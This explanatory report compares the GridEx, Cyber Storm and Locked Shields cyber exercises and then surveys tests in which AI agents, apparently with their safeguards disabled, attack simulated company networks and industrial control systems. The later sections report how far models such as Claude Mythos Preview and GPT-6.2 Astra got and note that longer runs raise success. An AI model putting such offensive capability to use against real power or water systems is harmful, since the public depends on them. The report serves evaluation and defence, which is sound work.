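GridEx's planners can complete the first four of the five links between a digital intrusion and public harm, including the physical effect, by writing that they have happened. The attackers who cut power to customers of three Ukrainian companies in 2015 needed months of preparation, whereas a GridEx planner can create the same outage in the exercise by sending players an inject, a scripted message about a new event.

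The scenario's writers decide how the intruders get in months before the exercise. Players may investigate the route, and a good analyst may work it out, but working it out doesn't show that a real attacker would have found that route or got through it.

Players also can't easily stop the attack from reaching its next stage once the script calls for it. Suppose a utility's security team spots the ransomware within minutes and isolates every affected machine. That might end a real attack, but the exercise's events list has the data links failing at ten o'clock, and the other players are waiting for something to do. A flexible planner might reward the team by softening the next inject, but can't cancel the rest of the day. An exercise in which the attack always reaches its next stage can't show how often real attacks would fail at that point. In the cases from Saudi Arabia, Poland and Mexico,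 failure at some stage protected the public.

The last link, in which the physical effect reaches people, differs from the earlier ones because the players' work affects the outcome. They practise switching to manual operation, finding spare parts, reaching the right people and telling customers the truth. GridEx lets them rehearse the kind of quick recovery that limited the harm in Ukraine and Poland. Its results are therefore relevant to how much harm an attack would do after causing a physical effect, but hardly relevant to whether a human or AI attacker could cause one.

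After GridEx V, some participants asked for more cybersecurity exercises. HSToday reported that the organisers promised to look for "leading-edge cyber training capabilities" through their ties to the US Energy Department and the national laboratories. If that training used working systems, a security team that isolated the infected machines in time would stop the attack, and the planners would need another activity for the other players.

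## What does Cyber Storm test?

Cyber Storm tests how well companies and government agencies work together during a cyberattack that hits many of them at once. In the two latest editions with published reports, the attackers worked only through computers, whereas in GridEx they also made physical attacks, such as shooting at a substation or bombing a telephone exchange. Physical consequences were a major part of the 2022 Cyber Storm scenario but only a minor part of the 2024 one.

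### Twenty years of exercises

The Department of Homeland Security held the first Cyber Storm in 2006, before its cybersecurity agency, CISA, existed. According to CISA, more than 115 organisations took part, from government and the information technology, communications, energy and air transport industries. HSToday reports 500 players.

The two-year cycle has had one long gap. After the 2010 exercise, the department split the fourth edition into 15 smaller events for states, federal agencies and foreign partners, and it did not hold a single large exercise again until March 2016. Since 2020, each edition has had 2,000 players or slightly more.

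Congress had long required Cyber Storm, and in a defence act of January 2021 it provided for an official National Cyber Exercise. The eighth Cyber Storm, in March 2022, was the first to hold that title, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022).

### Preparing Cyber Storm IX

CISA and the participating organisations spent about 18 months on the ninth edition. They held five large planning meetings, the first in December 2022. CISA presented the core scenario in August 2023, and in December the planners arranged its events in order in a master scenario events list. At the last meeting, a month before the exercise, they checked the timing, how one industry's problems would affect another, and what they expected players to do.

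In the story, the NS9 Snakes exploited careless software development and weak login controls, using fictional malware to take control of organisations' cloud accounts. Where an organisation had few systems exposed to the internet, the writers had the attackers still get in by tricking its employees with deceptive emails or infected websites.

CISA has also used ready-made storylines to keep organisations close to the shared plot. In the 2020 exercise, which was about attacks on the internet's core services, organisations chose from eight storylines, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2021). In 2022, planners used storylines to give players with similar systems similar problems. This should make two companies' responses somewhat easier to compare than in GridEx.

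The 2024 exercise mainly targeted food and agriculture, and 30 private organisations from that sector took part, including Kroger, Tyson Foods and Coca-Cola. In all, more than 100 private organisations from 12 industries took part, along with 35 federal departments and agencies. The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also participated. CISA counted 13 states as participants, but its participant list marks three of them as observers and three more as attending seminars.

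### Three days of play

Players responded to injects through their usual channels, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX Fact Sheet* (2024). If a group of employees couldn't log in, for example, players had to follow their organisation's plan, which could mean investigating the cause, calling in lawyers, reporting to the government or warning business partners.

In the 2022 exercise, the control cell released more than 2,650 prepared injects over three days and wrote extra ones in response to what players did. About 200 organisations took part (CISA, 2022), so there were roughly 13 prepared injects for each.

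Technical skill matters less in this kind of exercise than it would in a real attack. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Connecticut Public (2018) that players were practising their procedures for working together, not trying to solve the technical problems of an attack.

In 2024, staff from the cloud companies sat in a simulation cell, ready to help customers as they would in a real incident. Far fewer customers called than CISA had expected, and those who did asked about locked accounts, lost data and network connections. CISA took the low number of calls as a sign that organisations are slow to contact their cloud provider, but it also offered other explanations. Some organisations had their own procedures for cloud incidents and may not have needed help, and others had not yet discovered that they had a cloud problem when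 the exercise ended. The number of calls alone can't show why a particular player didn't ask for help.

### Findings, and who agreed on them

CISA drew its findings from notes taken during the exercise, questionnaires, debriefings and follow-up meetings. Many of the problems were mundane. Some organisations had no settled rule on whom to contact or what to tell them. Others lost their main means of communication and had no documented backup. Most participants had never read their cloud contracts closely, so they didn't know how long recovering an account would take or what documents they would need.

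Reporting to the government caused more frustration. If attackers hit a state's tax, health and transport departments, the state might have to report to a different federal department for each. Players who reported an incident during the exercise heard nothing back, and CISA concluded that this gave them little reason to report the next one.

The participants proposed a single place to report and thought CISA was the logical agency to run it. CISA has an interest in that conclusion, but the complaint about duplicate reports doesn't depend on which agency would collect them. CISA also published criticism of its own conduct, including the missing replies.

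Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, gave a more favourable account days after the exercise. According to Livesay (2024), in *CISA cyber leader highlights info-sharing takeaways from Cyber Storm exercise*, he said the exercise had shown how government and companies can work together on sensitive information in a crisis. The full report, published five months later, is less positive. Participants described federal agencies arguing at length over how secret a piece of information was, when much of it was already public or had come from companies in the first place.

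Both accounts could be true, because people may cooperate willingly under rules that slow them down. The report probably deserves more weight, since CISA had collected the questionnaires by then. But it is a negotiated document. After the 2022 exercise, all participants reviewed the public report before its release, and only those involved received a more detailed version. The public findings are therefore likely to be fair to the participants but unlikely to include the worst individual failures.

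### How far the scenarios reached into OT

Cyber Storm VIII dealt most directly with physical harm. One of its four objectives was to explore who does what in a cyber incident "with potential or actual physical impacts", and water companies joined as a new sector. The fictional attacker, called Network Controller, attacked both office networks and OT. In the script, it reached a company's OT network through an outside connection or, if the network had none, through malicious software on an engineer's laptop or a portable drive.

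The consequences included malfunctioning robots, closed plants, problems with water quality, and disrupted trains and buses. The players received all of this as news. CISA's public report does not explain how the ransomware in the scenario affected water quality, which a real attacker would have had to work out. As in GridEx, the organisers wrote the first four of the five links from intrusion to harm.

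In the exercise, many companies had trouble in both their office network and their OT but handled the two as separate incidents because their written procedures were separate. A team that treats a locked office computer and a malfunctioning pump as unrelated faults may miss the attacker's route from one to the other. Companies also realised that people who don't normally deal with cyber incidents have to take part when machinery is involved, and participants recommended stronger safety rules and more training for OT operators.

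The published scenario of Cyber Storm IX does not include operational technology (OT), although an early flyer listed examining "cyber-physical interdependencies" among the exercise's aims (CISA, 2022). Players faced an attack on cloud accounts and data, which slowed food deliveries to shops. These delays are a real-world effect, and a serious one if they last, but they came from disrupted business systems rather than from anyone commanding a machine to do something dangerous.

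The 2022 edition is much more useful as a model of an attack that passes from a network into machinery. CISA has no duty to return to OT every time, and a programme that covers a dozen industries has to rotate its themes.

### Playing the public

Press officers participate fully in Cyber Storm. The control cell runs imitation news sites and social media and updates them as the exercise unfolds. In 2022, players could also visit the attackers' sites and blogs. Angry customers complained online, journalists asked questions, and the attackers taunted their victims. Press officers gave interviews, published statements and replied to customers.

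CISA does not report a score for any of this. In 2022 it found that organisations which spoke up early could calm their customers and influence media coverage. The better-prepared ones had written standard statements in advance and chosen a spokesperson.

That advice is reasonable, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. Organisers played the customers, so if their posts grew friendlier after a quick statement, that shows how organisers think the public behaves. A real public may be less forgiving. The exercise is better evidence of whether an organisation could produce a statement at all, because real press officers had to write it and real managers had to approve it.

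Players often didn't know how large the attack was, so they also used the imitation social media to help them judge its size. Some said their senior managers would not have got involved so quickly without news that other organisations had the same trouble. In several cases, a news report about another victim prompted players to get in touch and share what they knew.

Real news is a less dependable guide to an attack than the news in the exercise, whose writers knew exactly what the attackers had done, even when they chose to plant a rumour. A turbine stopped during the Polish attacks of December 2025, but the public did not learn of it for seven months.

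### Many partial views of one attack

Cyber Storm is most distinctive for its evidence on what happens when each organisation sees only part of an attack. In the 2024 scenario, food companies could see which of their own files were missing but not whether their competitors had lost files too. The cloud provider served many of the victims but couldn't look inside their data. Food companies often bought the service through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider.

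Participants struggled to combine these views even when one of them had the missing information. Industry threat-sharing centres sometimes received information from one member, passed it to the government, and were then asked not to share it with their other members. The 12 countries in the exercise, including the United States, told one another in general terms what was happening but withheld technical details they considered too sensitive, so none of them fully understood the campaign.

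The federal government also had difficulty rating the attack. CISA and the agencies that helped with the assessment rated it "High", but the Cyber Response Group, which the White House's National Security Council convenes, thought its size alone made it "Severe", a higher rating. Some important agencies had contributed nothing to the first assessment because they had no staff to spare. CISA saw this as a warning, since a real crisis elsewhere could occupy the same people. The absences could equally be a product of the exercise, because an agency that neglects a fictional attack might still find staff for a real one.

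Some coordination worked well. In 2022, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, Australia, Britain and New Zealand wrote a joint warning during the exercise, a first for Cyber Storm. CISA then explained it to the players in a conference call. About a month later, the same three US agencies and the Department of Energy issued a real warning about attackers who could take full control of certain industrial devices. The people involved had recently practised much the same task, though the timing doesn't prove that the exercise helped.

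Permission seems to have been a bigger obstacle to sharing information in these exercises than technology was. Players had information that would have helped others but were unsure whether they could share it, or with whom. They also preferred to deal with people they had already met, such as staff at CISA's regional offices.

The organisers know which events belong to the same attack, but the players don't. For the 2022 exercise, the organisers took care to keep this hidden information consistent across all the groups of players. They could therefore check whether a player had connected the right events, and how soon. A scripted test of an AI system would need the same check. CISA's public reports on the 2022 and 2024 exercises record that players lacked the wider picture, but not how many eventually worked it out or how soon.

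### Cyber Storm X

In a commentary that Targeted News Service carried on 13 August, CISA's Jason Wells announced the tenth Cyber Storm for autumn 2026 but gave no exact date. He expected 2,000 infrastructure owners and operators to take part, from large national companies to local utilities. A year earlier, WaterISAC's *Water Sector Cyber Resilience Briefing* (2025) had offered water companies an introduction to the exercise, describing it as a response to a coordinated cyberattack.

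Wells named AI risks as one of several new threats to infrastructure, along with geopolitical activity and compromised edge devices (the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet). The commentary did not say whether AI would be part of the scenario. Even if AI were included, a scripted AI attacker would test only how the players respond, not whether AI could carry out the attack.

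By early December 2026, CISA had published no findings from Cyber Storm X. Its reports on the previous two exercises each came out five months afterward, so a report on an autumn exercise would be due in spring 2027.

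## How does Locked Shields run and score live attacks?

Locked Shields gives every blue team its own copy of the same computer network, and one red team attacks all the copies. Because the attacks are real, a good defence can stop them. The organisers deduct points for successful attacks and award points for keeping services running, investigating incidents, writing reports, and answering lawyers and journalists.

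### One network, many copies

In the fictional scenario, the island state of Berylia is in conflict with its neighbour Crimsonia, a name that GridEx also used in 2025. Each blue team plays a rapid-reaction team that has come to help Berylia, and the red team attacks on Crimsonia's behalf. The blue teams get one day to learn their way around the network before two days of attacks, according to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022) by Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, who have all helped to organise the exercise.

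One day is a short time for a network of this size. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) reports that each team defends more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including office computers, industrial control systems and 5G equipment. The four teams from the 2024 exercise studied in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) had between 118 and 285 members.

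The organisers also work in colour-coded teams. A green team builds and maintains the cyber range. A white team runs the game, including the scenario, the injects and most of the scoring, while a yellow team follows the overall situation and assesses the blue teams' reports. The organisers and the red team gather in Tallinn, while most blue teams connect from their own countries, according to *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* by Ottis (2024), a member of the white team since the exercise began.

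Some members of the white team play the network's ordinary users. They log in, try to do their work and open a support ticket when something fails. If an attack depends on an employee opening a malicious file, the red team asks one of these simulated users to open it, on the assumption that a deceptive email has fooled them. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 had to write emails that fooled real employees. Locked Shields doesn't test that skill, but it does test what happens after a user opens the file.

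### Keeping the attacks comparable

All blue teams start under identical conditions. The red team follows a campaign plan that sets a time for each objective, and it may use any type of attack. The blue teams may not strike back, and they may not disconnect their systems from the network, because they have to provide services while they defend them.

The attackers usually steal or alter data first and try to knock systems out only in the last stages. This order probably keeps the exercise going, since a team whose network is down has little left to defend. It also means that early service failures are usually caused by the blue team's own overzealous protection, according to Mäses and colleagues.

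People carry out many of the attacks, so the organisers hold workshops beforehand to bring the red team's members to a similar level. Mäses and colleagues concede that equal treatment of the defending teams is still impossible, because some attackers are more experienced and some objectives take far more effort than others. Human attackers can change approach when a defence is unexpectedly good, which is more realistic but makes the comparison between teams less fair. The red team also uses automated attacks, which are easier to compare because every team can face the same one.

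Parts of the blue teams' networks also join to form shared infrastructure, so neighbouring teams have to cooperate to distribute power, for example. This is good practice for a real crisis, but one team's result may depend partly on its neighbour.

### How a team earns and loses points

Technical work usually accounts for 65 to 75 percent of the score, and reports, legal work and communication make up the rest. The organisers set the exact weights each year. In 2022 they gave equal total points to keeping services running and to resisting attacks. If uptime were worth less, a team could raise its score by switching its systems off to protect them.

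Automated checks measure most of the uptime. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the system that made more than 34 million checks during the 16 hours of play in 2018. Under the formula then in use, a service with weight W that was up for a fraction U of the game earned W^U points.

The formula deducts points for even short failures. A service with a weight of 1,000 earns 1,000 points if it never fails. If it is down for 1 percent of the game, or about ten minutes, it earns 933. If it is down for 10 percent, or 96 minutes, it earns only about 500. More important services lose a larger share of their points for the same downtime. After 96 minutes of downtime, a service with a weight of 100 would keep 63 percent of its points, compared with about 50 percent for one with a weight of 1,000.

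In 2021 the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve. They reasoned that users tolerate a short interruption, then quickly lose patience, and in the end hardly care whether a service works 5 or 10 percent of the time. Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed on whether real users feel this way.

Some teams have tried to fool the checks by setting up dummy services that answer any request, or by replacing a working website with a copy that looks the same but doesn't work. The organisers responded with checks that behave more like a customer, logging in and putting goods in a shopping basket. They also disguise the scoring computers as ordinary visitors, because a team that recognised them could let them in and block everyone else. The simulated users are another safeguard, because they can't do their work on a dummy service. The team loses more points the longer their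 tickets stay unresolved.

In the forensics part, specialists on each team search files for traces of an intruder and submit answers, most of which a computer marks. People grade the rest of the work. Each team writes a situation report and a threat report in each of the exercise's four phases. It also answers legal questions, handles social media and sometimes gives live interviews. Graders mark the reports, legal answers and media work on a scale from 0 to 12, and the organisers then convert each grade into points based on the task's importance.

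In an invented example, attackers break into a server that shows a water plant's operators how full the tanks are, and the organisers deduct 300 points. The team's repairs make the server unavailable for 96 minutes. The server has a weight of 1,000, so the team loses another 500 points under the 2018 formula. A simulated journalist then asks whether the water is safe, and the team's press officer answers at once, without asking the engineers, that there has been no attack. The graders give this answer 4 out of 12, so the team earns 200 of the task's 600 points.

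The team loses almost as many points for the careless statement as for an hour and a half of downtime. A press officer with no technical skill might have earned most of those points by admitting the problem and promising an update. The score in this example does not depend on what happened to the water.

### What separated the teams in 2024

Tammsoo obtained the 2024 scores from the official exercise report and replaced the teams' names with letters. Team P won. The table below combines the three types of attack and the two types of report, and leaves out small adjustments such as the penalty for restoring a machine to its original state.

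| Category | Team P | Team J | Team H | Average of 18 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | −4,658 | −4,291 | −9,610 | −8,938 |
| Automated uptime checks | 16,463 | 15,634 | 14,908 | 15,420 |
| Usability for simulated users | 10,371 | 9,752 | 8,411 | 8,667 |
| Forensics | 8,518 | 7,989 | 8,406 | 7,608 |
| Reports | 13,989 | 16,267 | 13,782 | 14,251 |
| Legal | 14,478 | 12,158 | 14,505 | 12,226 |
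| Strategic communication | 4,667 | 4,851 | 4,667 | 5,192 |
| Total | 63,053 | 62,527 | 55,069 | 54,246 |

Team J resisted the attackers slightly better than the winner, Team P, but finished 526 points behind. Team P earned 2,320 more points than Team J for legal work, although Team J made up nearly all of that difference with better reports. The final margin was small enough that slightly different scoring weights could have reversed the order.

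Team H lost more points to attacks than the average team, and its services were less available and less usable. It still finished a little above average overall, mainly because of its lawyers. That is reasonable for an exercise that trains whole national teams, but someone who saw only the total score might conclude that Team H was fairly good at stopping attacks.

### Power, water and other industrial systems

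Locked Shields has included industrial equipment since at least 2017. That year, each team defended a virtual airbase whose power supply, drones and aircraft fuelling equipment were among the targets, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber defenders fight hackers in high-tech Estonia war games* (2017). The 2018 network contained Siemens PLCs and drone flight controllers. According to iTrust (2022), a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the 2022 scenario included water purification, a power grid, a central bank's financial systems and a 5G network.

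The range consists mostly of virtual machines, but Ottis lists power, water, air defence, 5G and satellite communication as systems with some physical components. Siemens (2020) announced that it had helped to include power grids in the exercise since 2017, using its own grid-control software and remote terminal units, the devices that connect a substation to a control centre. Teams defend control centres and substations that depend on one another. The exercise also lets Siemens see how attackers approach its products.

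To show what an attack would do to a grid, the organisers need a simulation of the electricity as well as a real controller, so that an open breaker cuts off some customers and perhaps overloads another line. Siemens describes the control equipment but not such a simulation.

The water plant is better documented. For the 2021 exercise, iTrust (2021) supplied a software copy, or digital twin, of a working water treatment plant that it keeps for research. Separate programs simulate each PLC and equipment such as pumps and valves, and a SCADA program supervises them all. iTrust shortened the simulated plant from six stages to three and installed a copy for every blue team. Each team could watch and operate its plant from three identical screens while the red team attacked it.

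The plant had to be simulated in software because iTrust has only one real plant, and more than 20 teams could not defend it at once. The software twin can also run up to 100 times faster than the real plant, and one of its developers added a recorder that stores the plant's changing state. The organisers could therefore work out afterwards what an attack had done to the simulated process, as well as which computers the attackers had reached.

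The twin's level of physical detail is less clear. iTrust's *Cyber Twins* says the twin "mimics the behaviour of every cyber component" of the original. That covers the controllers, but not necessarily the physical equipment. A real pump that runs dry may overheat and break, but a simulated pump does so only if someone has programmed it to. Without such detail, the twin can show that an attacker stopped the pump, but not whether the pump would need replacing.

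The iTrust centre returned with an improved virtual gas pipeline in 2024 (iTrust, 2024) and with the water plant in 2025, when it also joined the red team (iTrust, 2025). Locked Shields has thus used real controllers in some parts of the exercise and simulated processes in others.

In the published scoring categories for 2022, the organisers divided successful attacks into those on websites, networks and users' computers, with no category for physical damage. If an attack stopped the water plant, a team might lose points in one of these categories or for lost uptime, but its total score would not show that the water had stopped.

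Mäses and colleagues mention a task that concerns the state of a plant. Before planned maintenance, a team has to submit a screenshot of a SCADA system to prove that it is in the proper condition. This tests whether the defenders can find and read the right display. The screenshot is weak evidence of the plant's actual state, because an attacker could have falsified the display.

### The 2026 exercise

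CCDCOE announced about 8,000 attacks for the 2026 exercise, which ended on 24 April. If that is the total for all 16 teams, each team faced about 500, or roughly one every two minutes if the game lasted as long as in 2018. At that rate, most of the attacks must have been small or automated.

The teams defended power grids, air defence, 5G networks, and systems for managing satellites and battles. CCDCOE added an election system, and exercise director Dan Ungureanu described defending it as training to protect the "democratic integrity" of member nations. More than 100 companies and other partners contributed, including Siemens, Hitachi Energy and iTrust.

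Latvia and Singapore's joint team came first, according to LMT Group's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The joint team of Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland came second, and that of France and Sweden came third. LMT, a Latvian telecommunications company, had seven employees on the winning team. *Locked Shields 2026* (Kovacs, 2026) names the same three teams as the highest scorers but does not rank them.

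The organisers had tested the range a month earlier in a full rehearsal called the Partners' Run. Companies, universities and defence organisations formed 16 teams and faced about 6,000 attacks on 25 and 26 March. The University of Tartu (2026) reported that its joint team with the Estonian Defence League won for the second year in a row. The team's leaders had started preparing in December. Ungureanu said that the organisers use what they learn from the rehearsal to improve the main exercise, according to *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) by USTP, an Austrian university that took part.

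CCDCOE's statements about AI in 2026 were mostly general. It announced that its partners had made it possible to use AI "across key components of the exercise", but did not name the components. Its representative told Rozouvan that large language models were a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, in a form that had not existed a year earlier. The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, also said that AI was changing both sides.

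AI agents have helped to defend in at least the rehearsals, where a joint team from CCDCOE and Swiss and Dutch defence institutions has experimented with them, according to team member Pihelgas (2026). The security company Alias Robotics reports in *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) that it supplied a semi-autonomous AI system, which worked under human supervision, in the main 2026 exercise. The organisers have described automated attack tools but have not reported an AI agent on the red team.

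### What the scores measure

A Locked Shields score measures how well a team did compared with the other teams that year, under that year's scoring weights. The systems, attackers and weights change from year to year, so a team whose score rises has not necessarily improved.

We can learn much less about the attackers from the scores. CCDCOE trains attackers in a different exercise, Crossed Swords. At Locked Shields, the red team's job is to give the defenders a demanding and reasonably equal test, and the organisers make sure the red team has something to attack. The weaknesses in the network include hidden back doors that the red team planted itself, according to Dijk and colleagues. An attacker who uses one of these hasn't had to find a way in. The attacker in Monterrey had no such help, and a single password stopped the intrusion before it reached the water utility's industrial systems.

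The blue teams plan for this. A member of Team F told Tammsoo that patching 19 of 20 serious flaws achieves nothing if the red team knows about the twentieth. The team therefore isolated its web applications from the rest of the network so that an attacker who took over one could not go further, and the member said that none did. This was a sensible plan against well-informed attackers, but a real company might gain more from patching the 19, because a real intruder may never find the last one.

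The number of attacks is also a poor measure of the red team's ability. An attempt on a website and a long campaign against a power station can each count as one attack, and CCDCOE's figure of 8,000 doesn't show how many succeeded. Even a full list of successes would reflect the attackers' skill as well as the flaws they had planted, the users who opened files on request, and the quality of the defending team.

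The identical networks are still useful for studying attackers. If the red team tries the same attack on 16 copies and succeeds on four, the starting conditions can't explain the difference, so an investigator can look at what the defenders did and which attacker carried out the attack. A single exercise at one company doesn't allow this comparison. But the full exercise takes place only once a year, and Dijk and colleagues want a test environment that people can use repeatedly without needing a human red team each time.

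Locked Shields also produces much better records than a questionnaire. Dijk and colleagues published more than 400 gigabytes of network traffic and over six million log entries from the 2024 rehearsal, and labelled the attackers' traffic. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct what the red team did, including its failed attempts. But Dijk and colleagues warn that real attacks are subtler than those in exercises and use a wider range of strategies. The red team has only two days and must follow a timetable, while real attackers may spend months inside a network, as they did in Ukraine.

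## How far do AI agents get in simulated attacks that lead to industrial systems?

AI agents can sometimes complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, at least when nobody is defending the system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs tests that resemble Locked Shields with an AI agent as the red team and no blue team. In May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven steps of AISI's industrial attack, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newest models in February averaged fewer than 1.5 steps.

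### Results from the autumn of 2026

AISI's hardest range to date is Zero Energy, which, despite its name, simulates the office network of a research company, not a power plant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they finished. Its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. The median was 15.4 hours, so the five hours in that headline presumably refer to the fastest run.

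The designers of most ranges plant weaknesses for the attacker to find. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security. AISI wanted to find out whether a model can discover an attack path by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Each agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the research department's computers. It received only this objective, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

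AISI listed many reservations. It had disabled the models' safeguards. Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A misconfigured router also let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

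Zero Energy is still relevant to industrial systems because earlier models failed in Cooling Tower's office-network sections, before they reached the industrial controls. A model that can break into a hardened office network would probably get through those sections more often, but that would not show how it would handle the controls.

The consultancy Booz Allen has tested that part of the path in its own isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 took more than six months, but they had to stay hidden, and the difficulty of crossing a laboratory network depends on how it was built. Booz Allen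 also sells security services. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that unfamiliar industrial equipment will delay an AI agent for long.

Frenos, a security company, tested a more limited skill, planning an attack. It gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced successful plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent. The strongest American open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 5 percent.

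Oddly, frontier models did much worse than the leaders. Some may have refused to help, which would lower their scores without showing a lack of ability, but Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check. The test used a simple set-up, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved the results. A model that produces a successful plan can recognise a path to the equipment but might not be able to follow it on a working network.

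### How AISI's two ranges work

AISI's other range from the spring, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must identify the machines on the network, exploit their flaws, steal passwords and move from one section to the next. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, which lead through office IT to an industrial control system.

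Both attacks begin after the intruder has gained access to the network, so the agent doesn't have to fool an employee with an email. The tests on these ranges therefore take the first of the five links between an intrusion and public harm as given, and measure what the agent can do from there.

The agent follows a fairly simple loop in which it reasons about what to do, uses a hacking tool, reads the result and repeats. AISI allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. No current model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses earlier parts of the run as it continues.

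For each model, AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. The average helps compare weaker models, which would otherwise all score zero, but it counts every step equally even though some are harder. By February 2026, the best run on the company network had completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69 percent. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the attack's 14 hours, or 43 percent. The remaining ten steps would take an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the completed steps.

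These hours are rough. In later publications, AISI put the whole attack at 20 hours instead of 14.

### From one step to seven

Progress on the company network was steady until early 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Seven models released over those eighteen months also attempted Cooling Tower. Only the latest models completed any steps reliably, averaging 1.2 to 1.4 out of 7, and no run got past the third step.

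AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack on the company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run had reached two months before. The model failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI cautioned against concluding that it was bad at attacking OT.

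OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. It completed the company network range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that it too failed Cooling Tower on the earlier IT steps. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges.

| Model | Company network: average steps of 32 | Company network: runs completed | Cooling Tower |
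|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Not given | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise rates. If a model completes a range in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is firmer evidence, because it shows that the model can complete the attack, whatever its exact success rate.

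AISI's shorter tests also suggest a sudden improvement. Each tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February, AISI calculated that the length of task, in expert time, that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the two models properly.

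The second Mythos Preview result shows that a developer can improve a model without renaming it, so a failure that testers record on Cooling Tower may be out of date within weeks.

### What it means to complete Cooling Tower

An agent completes Cooling Tower by finishing all seven steps of the attack. If the last step is getting a controller to accept a command, the agent has reached the third link, usable control of a device. To reach the fourth, a lasting physical effect, it would also have to stop the simulated cooling system and keep it stopped. AISI announced the three successes without describing what happened to the simulated plant, so they don't establish the fourth link, but they do show that Mythos Preview can combine an attack on an office network with one on industrial controls.

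The announcement also doesn't describe the route the successful runs took. Agents don't always follow the path a range's designers intended, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy showed. An agent that finds a shortcut may finish a range without solving the problem the range was built to pose.

Some shortcuts are legitimate, though. The attackers who stopped the Polish turbine also got in through a configuration error. If a real plant could easily have the same error, finding it is part of the skill. An unplanned route counts against a result if it exists only because of how the testers built the simulation. Testers can tell these cases apart only if they record the agent's path as well as its score.

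Some test setups include the physical side. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, runs a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant for CISA. According to Anthropic, researchers there had Claude imitate attacks on it so they could find weaknesses, fix them and rerun the same attack. The researchers had already written some tools that made it easier for Claude to act on the network, so the work is better evidence of what experts can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone.

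### More tokens, cheaper models

An attacker can improve an agent's results by letting it run longer. On AISI's ranges, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the agent needed no special expertise. A failure at 100 million tokens therefore doesn't show that the agent would fail with more, and a government's hackers could afford many more.

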